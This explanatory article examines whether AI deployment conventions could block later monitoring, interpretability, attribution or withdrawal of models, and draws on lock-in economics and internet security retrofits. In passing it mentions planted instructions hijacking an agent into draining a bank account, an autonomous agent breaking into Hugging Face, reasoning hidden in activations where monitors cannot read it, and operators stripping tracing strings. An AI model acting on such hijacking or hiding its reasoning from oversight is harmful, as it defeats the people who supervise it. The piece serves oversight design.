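# Which AI deployment conventions could make later alignment measures hard to add

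## Deployment conventions and the safety measures that depend on them

A deployment convention is a shared way of building, serving, releasing or licensing AI systems that others come to rely on, whether or not it is a formal standard. Companies adopt conventions for practical reasons, such as saving engineering work with a common format or avoiding a negotiation with a familiar licence. Some conventions also determine what people can later find out about an AI system or do about it. An alignment intervention is any measure that detects, explains or corrects unwanted behaviour in an AI system, such as monitoring, interpretability, retraining or withdrawal. Lock-out occurs when an earlier convention makes a later intervention infeasible or too costly. Whether a convention causes lock-out depends on how models work and on who holds which part of them.

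### From training to tool calls

A language model consists of learned numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. A developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The developer then refines the model for particular tasks and kinds of behaviour, a stage called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, capabilities increasingly improve through techniques developers apply after the initial training. So a developer can change a model a good deal without building a new one, provided it still controls the copies in use.

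A model's weights stay fixed while it answers a question. Its activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an answer, change with every input and are lost unless somebody stores them. Many models are also reasoning models, which write text called a chain of thought (CoT) as they work toward an answer or action.

Few users handle a model's weights or activations. Usually, a company keeps the model on its own servers and offers an application programming interface (API), through which a customer's program sends inputs and receives outputs. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call this the default way to deploy a capable agent, because it spares the operator the expense of hosting and gives immediate access to the strongest models. The company sees the text sent and received and the account that made the request, but not what the customer's software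 then does with the output.

An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. Chocron and colleagues built a simple one for an experiment in breaking into websites. On each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning and a single tool call, a structured request for other software to do something. An ordinary program carried out the call and returned the result to the model. The loop repeated until the model called a tool named "finish" or ran out of its twenty turns. The model had sixteen tools to choose from, six of them decoys.

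The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used format for tool calls. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. An example request in a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post names a tool ("search"), supplies an argument ("otters"), and includes a label for the software that sent it ("my-app", version 1.0).

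This section covers five deployment conventions. Agent tool protocols such as MCP set how an agent requests actions from outside software. Under API-only access, the developer keeps the weights, and everyone else can only send inputs and receive outputs. Weight release lets anyone download, run and alter the weights. Training data licences determine what a developer may train on, and training data records determine what information about that data survives. With latent reasoning, a model does its multi-step working in activations instead of written text, so nobody can simply read it.

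### What each intervention needs

Monitoring needs signals that a person or another model can read, such as outputs, tool calls or the chain of thought. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an "oversight layer" made up of a system that detects when an agent needs outside intervention and an interface through which someone can step in. In one of its examples, an attacker's planted instructions hijack an agent into draining its user's bank account. A monitor could catch the transfer request. It could also catch the plan earlier, in the chain of thought, but only if the model plans in words.

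Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, requires access to activations and usually weights, which researchers call white-box access. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Chocron and colleagues used one to detect thirty conversational writing patterns in what a model was processing. A customer who receives only the model's outputs could not have run it. For the equivalent task on web pages, however, they used a classifier that works on plain text, so whether a measure needs activations has to be established case by case.

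Attribution means working out which agent did something and who is responsible for it. In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used analysis agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, but still could not tell which model had powered it. OpenAI had meanwhile noticed anomalies in one of its own evaluations. The attack traffic contained no standard identifier pointing to OpenAI, and Chocron and colleagues report that the attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected.

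Knowing which model an agent runs on is not enough to identify the agent. Chan and colleagues distinguish a model from an agent instance, which is the model as set up for one particular user, with its own history, tools and memory. Two instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently. Labels that identify the release do not distinguish between them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes two agents from one release that share both a version tag and a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint computed from them). When agents delegate to other agents, even a good label on the last one does not show who requested the action or which agent planned it. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing such systems, therefore requires each log entry to state who made the original request, which agent planned the action, which one executed it, with what tool and under whose authority.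 If a log keeps only a summary such as "the agent decided X", nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent was acting on a delegated decision or its own.

To correct a model, a developer must be able to update or withdraw it. If it serves the model through an API, it can change what its customers use by replacing the copy on its own servers. It can't replace or withdraw copies on other people's disks.

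Investigators need training records to trace a model's fault to its source. Suppose a model gives dangerous dosing advice about one drug. Retraining might suppress the answer without anyone learning where it came from. An investigator has to know what the developer trained the model on to find out whether the cause was a bad document, a mislabelled dataset or deliberate tampering. The same records would show which other models might have picked up the fault.

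### Four conditions for lock-out

It does not follow that a convention locks out every measure it inconveniences. For a claim of lock-out to succeed, four things have to be true together:

1. Dependence: a named intervention needs some property, P.
2. Removal: the convention removes P, or never records it.
3. Costly restoration: bringing P back needs many parties to change together, or needs something that nobody can redo.
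4. No substitute: nothing else gives the same result.

The test is this reference's own, and a claim must meet every condition to pass. The dependence condition requires a named measure because almost any restriction is bad for "safety" in general, and an argument at that level can never fail. The two routes in the costly restoration condition differ because coordination, though slow and expensive, sometimes happens, while no amount of cooperation in 2030 can recover a log that nobody kept in 2026.

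Lock-out requires all four conditions to hold, so it can be much less likely than any one of them. If each condition is 80% likely and they are independent, the probability of lock-out is about 41%. Real cases are harder to estimate because the conditions may well be correlated, and both the cost of restoration and the quality of a substitute are matters of degree.

Lock-out also differs from lock-in, in which users keep a technology, even if another would serve them better, because no individual user would gain enough to justify the expense and effort of switching. A convention can be locked in for decades without locking out any intervention, if none depended on what the convention removed. Lock-out can also persist after a convention ends. If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, they would still have no control over the copies already downloaded.

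Chan and colleagues come close to making the argument. They warn that widespread adoption of insecure or otherwise harmful agent infrastructure could be difficult to reverse, because a party that leaves a common protocol may lose important traffic and may not benefit until enough others leave too. This is a good reason to think that restoring a missing feature would be difficult, but they don't establish whether a particular safety measure needs that feature or whether something else could do the same job.

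### An example: which agent sent the request?

If a shop opens its catalogue to agents through MCP, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent could flood it with requests, much like in a case Chocron and colleagues describe. The shop would want to block that agent and contact its operator without blocking all the other agents.

The safety measure depends on the convention if the shop needs a reliable mark on each request that identifies the agent instance. That need is plausible here, but it would not be in every incident. For example, the Hugging Face intruder got in through a malicious dataset, and no identity field in a tool protocol would have exposed it.

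Removal holds fairly clearly. Under the July 2026 specification, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), a server must reject a request that omits the protocol version or the client's capabilities, but the field for the client's name and version is optional. Senders fill in that field themselves without verification by the protocol, and the specification advises against relying on it for security decisions. Even an accurate entry would not help the shop much, since every copy of "my-app" 1.0 could send the same one.

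It is harder to judge how difficult it would be to restore a trustworthy identifier. Adding a field is easy, because the protocol already lets third parties attach their own metadata to a request. Getting enough clients to send a trustworthy identifier and enough servers to require one is harder, because a server that required it alone would lose customers. Old versions also stay in use. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a guide for developers using the official TypeScript toolkit, software written for the 2025-era protocol keeps using it unless its developer opts in to the new one. However, the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes shows that the maintainers removed the protocol's sessions and its opening handshake in a single revision. They also adopted a policy that allows a deprecated feature to be removed after as little as twelve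 months. The maintainers could therefore probably add an identifier, but its adoption would take longer.

The claim is weakest on substitutes, because some existing tools do part of the job. An OAuth token, a credential that lets software act for a user at a particular service, can help the shop trace an incident on its own site. But Chan and colleagues point out that it cannot link an agent's activity across services or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it. IP addresses are another partial substitute, but they change, and several users may share one.

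Chocron and colleagues propose another method that needs no identifier in the protocol. An authorised body places a distinctive string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, in content the agent will read, then asks the companies that host models to search their logs for it within a narrow time window. The matching session identifies the account. In their experiments, detection was near-perfect when the operator was not trying to hide. Some operators rewrite incoming text to strip out such strings. For these cases, the researchers use combinations of traits that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a conversation, so removing them also harms the agent's performance.

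This would give the shop what it wants if the hosting company keeps logs and answers authorised requests. It doesn't work for an agent whose operator runs the model on private hardware, a case the researchers place outside their scope. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 safety report, also notes that misuse is harder to trace for open-weight models. The lock-out claim therefore doesn't hold for hosted agents where such searches are available, but it still applies to self-hosted agents, where the argument is mostly about how hard restoration would be.

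### Lock-in of values, and dependence on AI

Philosophers who write about the long-term future use "lock-in" to mean the entrenchment of values or institutions, not of technical conventions. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill worries about a single value system taking control of the world, or a large part of it, and persisting for an extremely long time. Nick Bostrom's related idea is the singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The stakes are far higher than with a tool protocol, which could stay in use for thirty years without making anyone's values permanent.

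A narrower version concerns beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proves a result about a simplified model in which people and a language model keep updating on one another's stated views. If trust is strong enough for beliefs to amplify as they circulate (formally, if the spectral radius of the matrix of trust weights exceeds one), at least one participant's belief almost surely fails to converge to the truth. With 101 participants, this happens if the people and the AI discount each other's reports by a factor of less than ten. The paper also names forces that work against this effect, such as human fact-checking, but leaves open how they interact with this feedback loop.

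The other debate is about human dependence. *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI Lock-In" to mean excessive reliance on AI that erodes people's skills and their capacity to function without it, and that leaves societies exposed when the systems fail or become unavailable. Changing a protocol would not fix this, because a firm whose accountants can no longer close the books by hand would still have this problem even if every agent it used were identifiable.

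Dependence contributes to lock-out in one case, when a model needs to be withdrawn. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off, but finds it increasingly difficult to do so because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work and rehearsed transitions all make withdrawal easier, and none of them requires a change to how the model is served or released.

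## How a technology gets locked in, and how often

Something a convention left out is harder to restore when people are firmly attached to the convention. Economists have argued about this kind of lock-in for forty years, mostly over older technologies like typewriters, video recorders and nuclear reactors. They largely agree on how lock-in can happen, but not on how often it has left people with a worse technology than they could have had.

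Much of the theory starts from network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the width of the track. A railway benefits more from a particular gauge if the lines it connects to use the same one. Path dependence is the broader idea that an outcome can depend on early events, including accidents, as well as on which option was best.

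### Arthur's model of adoption

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both, but once many more drivers use one side, joining them is much safer, and eventually everyone does. A dog running into the road at the right moment could decide which side that is, and afterwards a small reward would not persuade any individual driver to change.

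W. Brian Arthur, an economist, turned this into a model that he published in its best-known form in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time in random order as their old machines wear out. Each has to pick A or B immediately and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains an amount *r* for each earlier adopter of the technology they choose. (Arthur let *r* differ between the two groups.) Someone who prefers A therefore compares

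- A: *a* + *r* × (number of earlier A adopters)
- B: *b* + *r* × (number of earlier B adopters)

where *a* is larger than *b*. This person gives up A once B's lead reaches (*a* − *b*) / *r*, their own preference advantage divided by the gain per earlier adopter.

If the preference advantage is 2 and *r* is 0.1, the threshold is a lead of 20. The two options tie at exactly 20, and we assume here that people then join the leader. Until that point everyone follows their own taste, so each adoption is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. Starting level, this random walk takes an average of 20 × 20 = 400 adoptions to reach a lead of 20 on one side. After 400 adoptions, a lead of 20 is a split of only 210 to 190, but from then on every newcomer picks the leader, including those who prefer the other technology.

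Stronger network effects cause lock-in much sooner. When *r* is 0.2, the threshold falls to a lead of 10 adoptions, which takes an average of 100 adoptions to reach. When *r* is 0.01, the threshold is a lead of 200, which takes an average of 40,000. A protocol that is nearly useless unless others use it should therefore get locked in early.

A better technology is more likely to win, but it can still lose. If A offered its supporters an advantage of 3 instead of 2, B would need a lead of 30 to win them over, while A would still need a lead of only 20 to win over B's supporters. A would then take the market 60% of the time and B 40%.

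The gap keeps growing after lock-in. A hundred adoptions later, the leader is 120 adoptions ahead, which is worth 12 to each newcomer. Someone who prefers the losing technology by 2 would now need a subsidy of 10 to choose it, whereas almost nothing would have been enough at lock-in. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive an excluded technology, while large ones would drive out the dominant technology.

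The result depends on benefits that keep growing with adoption. If they don't grow at all, the market splits about evenly, and if they level off, Arthur allows that both technologies may survive. People in the model also ignore what later adopters will do. Arthur expected that taking this into account would usually make lock-in worse, because a belief that one standard will prevail can come true even when there is little basis for it.

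### Benefits that fall on other people

In Arthur's model, each person chooses once, so nobody ever switches. Real users can switch, but they may have to buy new software, retrain staff or lose contact with everyone still on the old system. They will normally switch only if the benefit to them outweighs these drawbacks. This is a problem for safety measures, since much of their benefit goes to people other than the user.

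Suppose 1,000 companies run agents on a protocol that does not reliably identify them. Switching to a version that does would cost each company $10,000 and save it $4,000 through fewer disputes about what its agents had done. The public would save another $15,000 per company, because people could trace and stop agents that were harming them. The total benefit would be $19,000 per company, so if every company switched, society would be $9 million better off after costs. But each company would lose $6,000 by switching, so none of them does.

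All 1,000 companies would vote against the change even if they could make it together overnight. Chan and colleagues describe a different difficulty, in which a party leaving a common protocol may gain nothing until enough others follow. Companies facing that difficulty would switch if they were sure the others would too. To get the 1,000 companies to switch, somebody would have to pay each one more than $6,000, make it liable for at least that much of the harm, or require the new version. An agreement among the companies might be enough if they were mostly harming one another. Similar incentives have slowed the adoption of secure internet protocols.

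New adopters ignore the same benefit to other people. Suppose in Arthur's model that each adoption of B, but not of A, prevents harm worth 5 to others. That is more than twice anyone's preference advantage, but it is not part of anyone's payoff, so B still wins only half the time. If a law charged every adopter of A an extra 5 from the start, everyone would choose B. If the law took effect once A was more than 70 adoptions ahead, it would change no choices, because A's network advantage of more than 7 would outweigh the charge of 5 and a B supporter's preference of 2 combined. A locks in at a lead of 20 and needs only fifty more adoptions to reach a lead of 70.

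So lock-in and external benefits are separate problems that make each other worse. Being safer gives a convention no advantage while the choice is still open, and a penalty that would have settled the choice early on may have no effect later.

### The dispute over QWERTY

Page writes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that Arthur's 1989 article has more than 13,000 citations. But a model can only show that lock-in to a worse technology is possible. The best-known evidence that it happens comes from the typewriter keyboard.

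*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the QWERTY keyboard became locked in. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington took over the design in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals with other layouts were appearing. People then developed touch typing on Remington's keyboard. Offices bought machines with the layout typists knew, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so the differences were settled in favor of the layout typists already used. By the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY, just as new mechanisms were removing the mechanical reason for it.

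August Dvorak, an education professor, patented an alternative to the QWERTY keyboard in the 1930s, but few people adopted it. Part of Paul David's explanation is that employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because typists could take the new skill to another job. David noted that the wartime US Navy, not an ordinary business, experimented with retraining typists.

David relied on that experiment to show that QWERTY was worse. It supposedly found that the extra speed would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. A Library of Congress (2023) blog post still cites a reported production increase of about 74%.

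Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they recount that they had trouble finding the Navy report and eventually located a copy held by an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts.

The report describes fourteen Navy typists who spent 83 hours retraining on Dvorak keyboards and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another eighteen retrained on QWERTY and gained 28% from a starting speed of 29 words a minute. The report does not explain how either group was chosen. It gives intelligence and dexterity scores only for the Dvorak group. These scores suggest that the Dvorak typists had been typing well below their ability and so had more room to improve.

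The investigators also scored the two groups differently. For the Dvorak group, they compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, so the starting figure already included some of the improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Dvorak ran the experiment himself. Dvorak held the patent on the keyboard and was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion studies.

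Strong ran his own test in 1956 for the General Services Administration, which was considering the Dvorak keyboard for government offices. Ten government typists retrained on Dvorak for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, who improved faster. Strong recommended more QWERTY training instead of switching, and the government kept its keyboards.

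Later studies found retraining times closer to Strong's than to the Navy's. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster after 104 hours on Dvorak, and typists at Oregon State University had recovered up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither study gave a comparison group the same extra practice on QWERTY.

Strong's test has its own weaknesses. It was small, and Dvorak's supporters object to Strong's role in it, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. They also accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of bending facts themselves. More importantly, the test examined whether experienced typists should change keyboards, not which one a beginner should learn. Someone who believes in lock-in would expect retraining to be long and painful. The results do undermine the idea that a hugely better keyboard was available and would have paid for itself in days.

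Studies of hand and finger movements estimate that typing speeds on Dvorak and QWERTY differ by only a few percent. If Dvorak is 4% faster, someone who spends 100 hours retraining has to type for 2,500 hours to save that much time. A full-time typist might do that in under two years, but a person who types for an hour a day would need almost seven. Most people could therefore sensibly stay with QWERTY even if they knew all about Dvorak. Computer users no longer need new hardware to switch, since they can reassign the keys in software, but few have switched.

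David returned to the argument in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999) and in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*. The second paper argues that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than critics have assumed. The keyboard is still good evidence that a convention can outlive its original purpose by more than a century, but it gives little reason to think that anybody is much worse off as a result.

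### Video recorders and nuclear reactors

Home video is another standard example. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a web page explaining the 1989 article, lists VHS as an inferior technology that locked in the market. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, suggests nearly the opposite. Sony started selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. RCA launched its VHS machine in the summer of 1977, with four hours of recording to Betamax's two, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

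An early lead in a market with network effects can therefore disappear quickly if a rival offers something buyers want. But the buyers who wanted to record a whole football game benefited from the longer tape themselves, and they would have had much less reason to change formats if it had only helped their neighbours.

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI safety, since an accident harms people who never chose the reactor. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, noted that experts considered this design inferior to others. He attributed its dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. The design already had a long head start when a civilian market emerged. Understanding Society's *Technology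 lock-in accidents* (2018) treats this as a safety problem, in which the industry became stuck with a risky design that blocked safer and cheaper ones.

Other accounts complicate the story by describing the early prospects of gas-cooled reactors. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* calls Cowan's study a landmark and agrees that factors largely outside the technology drove the choice, but it also notes that gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. According to a history by Bupp and Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, Britain and France spent fifteen years trying to make their gas-graphite design the basis of the world's nuclear programmes. The French sold the last such plant in 1967.

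These facts can support either side. Perhaps two governments could not overcome the American head start in fifteen years of trying, as Arthur's model would predict. Or perhaps gas-graphite had powerful backers and a fair chance, and lost because customers had good reasons to prefer light water. Comparing the designs today does not settle the question, because reactors improve as engineers build and run more of them, and the alternatives never got comparable experience. When a technology improves with use, its superiority may be a result of its success rather than the cause, a point Arthur also made about steam cars.

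Cases like these can't show how often lock-in happens, because economists picked them for being striking. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) conclude that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes have no empirical support in private markets, and add that less is known outside them. David wrote in 1985 that it was an open empirical question how much of the world works like QWERTY. On the present evidence, large and lasting mistakes look uncommon where the people choosing a technology also bear the consequences. That is weak reassurance about agent protocols or model releases, where many of the consequences may fall on others.

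### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis think that much of the argument comes from using one term for three different situations:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but does no harm. Some old clocks had hands that turned anticlockwise, including a fifteenth-century one in Florence cathedral. Modern clocks all turn the other way, and nobody is worse off.
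- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be regrettable and costly to change, but nobody could have known at the time. Arthur thought the most common real case was a technology that suited the conditions when people adopted it and stopped suiting them later. One of his examples is the 1950s programming language FORTRAN.
- **Third degree:** the outcome is inefficient, and people could have avoided it. Somebody knew enough, and a feasible arrangement for doing better existed, but it didn't happen.

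Only the third degree is a failure that would justify intervention, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it is rare. They take an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B gives adopters more once enough people use it. On one reading of the figures, B becomes better for everybody after thirty adoptions. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if people know this and expect a hundred adopters, they will all choose B. If nobody knows it, nobody made an avoidable mistake, because that requires people who know which technology is better and still fail to profit from knowing.

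To profit, someone would usually have to own the better technology, subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis use the same payoffs to illustrate this with landowners in two towns competing for firms. If a hundred firms are expected, the owner in town B could afford to spend up to 2,090 to attract them and the owner in town A only 1,450, so town B, the better town, should win.

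This argument has two problems even for ordinary products. First, knowing the payoffs doesn't guarantee the right choice, because if everybody expects A to win, a person who chooses B alone still gets only 4. Second, Liebowitz and Margolis count keeping the existing technology as efficient if organising a switch would cost more than it is worth, so some of the rarity they find comes from their definition of efficiency.

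The argument has a larger gap when applied to safety, because an owner can recover only what users are willing to pay. In the example of the 1,000 companies, that is $4,000 out of a total benefit of $19,000, too little to cover the switching cost of $10,000. Nobody could profit from the safer protocol, even if they knew for certain that it was better for society. An open protocol such as MCP also has no owner who could charge later users for joining. Avoidable mistakes should therefore be more common with safety features than with keyboards or video recorders, although nobody has measured by how much.

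A lock-out of alignment measures could be second-degree or third-degree, since the four conditions for lock-out do not depend on what anyone knew beforehand. If researchers in 2032 invent a way to trace dangerous behaviour using a training detail that no developer had thought to record, the lock-out would be second-degree, an unlucky result of reasonable decisions. The missing agent identifier is different, because Chan and colleagues had already described the need for one in 2025. Leaving it out would be a third-degree mistake if protocol maintainers could require it at a cost below its total benefit, though whether the benefit is that large is still a guess.

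People can add a feature in advance when they know they will need it. If they cannot foresee a need, they can only try to keep conventions easy to change and record more information than they currently use. This is one response to the dilemma David Collingridge described, that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what is wrong with it.

A case can also move from the second degree to the third if people discover the flaw and leave it in place when a fix is still worth its cost. Each of the 1,000 companies would gain $9,000 by switching. If a regulator could organise the change for $2,000 per company, staying with the old protocol would be third-degree. If organising it cost $12,000 per company, Liebowitz and Margolis would say the companies were right to stay, even though everyone regretted the original choice. If nobody kept a training record, no later fix is possible, but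 by their definition the loss is still third-degree if someone could feasibly have kept the record and knew at the time that it was worth keeping.

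## What happened when security was added to the internet late

A retrofit adds a property to a system already in wide use. Engineers have had to retrofit security onto the internet many times because people adopted its main protocols before anyone had made them secure. Thaler and Aboba (2008) examined a set of cases in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, written for the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that advises on the internet's technical design. They found that poor security did not seem to stop a protocol from catching on, since attackers often take an interest only once it has enough users to be worth attacking. By then, any fix has to work with or replace the installed base, which is everything already built on or using the technology.

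The five retrofits below range from a quick success to a replacement that is half finished after thirty years. The slowest, IPv6, was mainly a response to an address shortage, not a security measure, but it best shows how hard it is to replace a protocol that everything else runs on.

### IPv6: replacing the base protocol

IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that most networks originally used, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses. In December 1995, engineers published its successor, IPv6, which has room for vastly more. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), another IAB study, describes the original plan, in which machines would run both versions until they all had IPv6, and operators could then retire IPv4.

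IPv4 and IPv6 cannot communicate directly. A network that installed IPv6 still needed IPv4 to reach networks that hadn't, so it paid to run two systems and gained almost nothing. Network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one IPv4 address, immediately helped whoever installed it and required no cooperation from anyone else. It also removed much of the reason to move to IPv6.

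Thaler finds little sign that outside pressure drove much IPv6 deployment. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives, Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, and the regional address registries cut their fees. Growth did not pick up until a few years after several regions had run out of IPv4 addresses. World IPv6 Day also helped because competing companies turned on IPv6 together, so none risked losing customers to the others if something broke.

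*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who reached it over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. The share was 73% in France and 10% in Spain. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (APNIC, 2026) gives a lower worldwide figure of 42%, because APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, weights each country by its number of internet users. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026), a network engineer objects that IPv6 makes up only about 10% of the traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. However, a reader of APNIC's post points out that the big content companies, which adopted IPv6 early, deliver much of their traffic from inside providers' networks, so that traffic does not pass through an exchange.

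Another reader estimates that adoption has risen by about ten percentage points every three years since 2018. At that pace, Google's figure would reach 95% around 2039.

### Encrypted web traffic

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, originally had no way to keep traffic confidential, so anyone on the network path could read a password or a card number. HTTPS sends the same traffic through an encrypted connection. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certification authority vouches that the site's operator controls its domain name.

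Most sites used to have to pay for certificates and manage them by hand. In September 2015 Let's Encrypt, a project of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), began issuing them free through automated software. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of page visits in Google's Chrome browser rose from about 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. ISRG (2025) uses figures from the Firefox browser, which show a rise from below 30% to around 80% worldwide in about five years.

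It is hard to say how much of this was due to the free certificates. Browsers were also labelling unencrypted sites "Not Secure", and companies that host many sites, such as Squarespace and Shopify, built Let's Encrypt into their services. ISRG's director also says the project cannot claim all the credit, in *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025).

HTTPS adoption has barely changed since 2020. Most of the remaining unencrypted visits in Chrome go to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Many networks use the same private address for different machines, so no authority can certify who owns it. On Linux, HTTPS accounts for 84% of all visits but nearly 97% of visits to public sites.

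DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, announced in October that Chrome now asks all users for permission before it makes an unencrypted connection, because an attacker may need only one. In an earlier trial limited to public sites, the median user saw less than one warning a week. If Chrome had done this in 2015, when most page visits were unencrypted, people would have had to click through warnings many times a day.

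HTTPS adoption was fast when measured from 2015, but the web dates from 1991, and HTTPS had been available for about twenty years before most page visits used it.

### Route-origin validation

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach through it, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. Basic BGP doesn't check whether announcements are true, so a network can attract traffic meant for another network, either through a typing error or on purpose.

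In the first part of the retrofit, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record, called a route origin authorisation, naming the network that may announce the block. In the second, called route-origin validation, other networks compare announcements with these records and reject those that conflict, and the records protect nobody until this happens.

Publishing signed records has gone well. They covered 67.43% of announced routes on 29 June 2026, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). Coverage can also grow quickly. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that coverage in China rose from 4% in April 2026 to 81% by July because the national registry published records for the country's main providers. A single record for China Mobile grew to cover almost 20,000 combinations of addresses and networks.

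Checking is much less common. In early 2026, APNIC put it at 26.6% worldwide, with 61.3% in the North American registry's region and 13.2% in APNIC's own. *Routing security in APAC* (APNIC, 2026) explains that operators often delay checking because they fear dropping legitimate traffic. The fear is reasonable, since a faulty record once knocked North Korea's small national network offline.

*RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) tested which networks do the checking themselves. The researchers announced a block of their own addresses, then gave selected validation servers a record that made the announcement look false. If a network could reach the block before the change but not afterwards, either it or an upstream provider was rejecting the route. Of 21,827 networks, 2,942 were fully protected, but only 1,127 did their own filtering. The others relied on larger networks. When Comcast, a large American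 provider, dropped the route, 94 networks lost it at the same time.

Counting networks therefore understates the protection. Kentik finds that false routes rarely spread to more than a third of the internet, because so many major networks reject them.

Even if every network checked routes, the checks would only confirm which network a route starts from, so an attacker could still invent a path that appears to start from the right one. Networks could help expose such paths by publishing a newer kind of record that lists their legitimate providers, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found that only about 0.5% of networks had done so.

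### TLS 1.3 and protocol ossification

TLS is the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. A browser and a server must agree on a version before using it. Up to version 1.2, the browser sent the highest version it supported, and the server replied with the highest version they had in common. An old server that received "1.3" should have answered "1.2".

Many did not. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, a third IAB study, report that announcing a new version made a significant share of connections fail. The bugs were in servers and in middleboxes, which are devices such as firewalls that sit between the two ends. Engineers call this loss of flexibility ossification, and it usually develops like this:

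1. A protocol includes a field that is supposed to vary, such as a version number, but for years everybody sends the same value.
2. A developer writes software that mishandles any other value. Nobody notices, because no other value ever arrives.
3. Customers install the software on equipment that they rarely update.
4. Somebody finally sends a new value, and some connections crash or hang.
5. Users blame the program that changed, so its maker goes back to the old value. The faulty equipment stays where it is.

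A low failure rate is enough to cause this. If 1% of sites broke when a browser announced a new version, a person who visited fifty sites would have about a 40% chance of encountering at least one broken site. Very few network paths blocked TCP Fast Open, a method of starting connections sooner, but Thomson and Pauly say those few were enough to prevent its deployment.

The designers of TLS 1.3, which came out in 2018, worked around the faulty equipment. A browser using TLS 1.3 writes "1.2" in the old version field and lists the versions it really supports in an extension, a type of add-on field that was already common in TLS. Both sides can also send a message left over from TLS 1.2, whose only function is to make the exchange look like TLS 1.2 to middleboxes. This worked, and all the major browsers now support TLS 1.3, but the original version field can no longer be used to announce new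 versions.

GREASE ("Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility") is an attempt to stop this from happening again. The designers of TLS set aside some values that will never mean anything, and a browser adds one of them at random to the list of options it offers. A correct server ignores the value, while a faulty one fails when its developer is still testing it, before thousands of customers have installed it.

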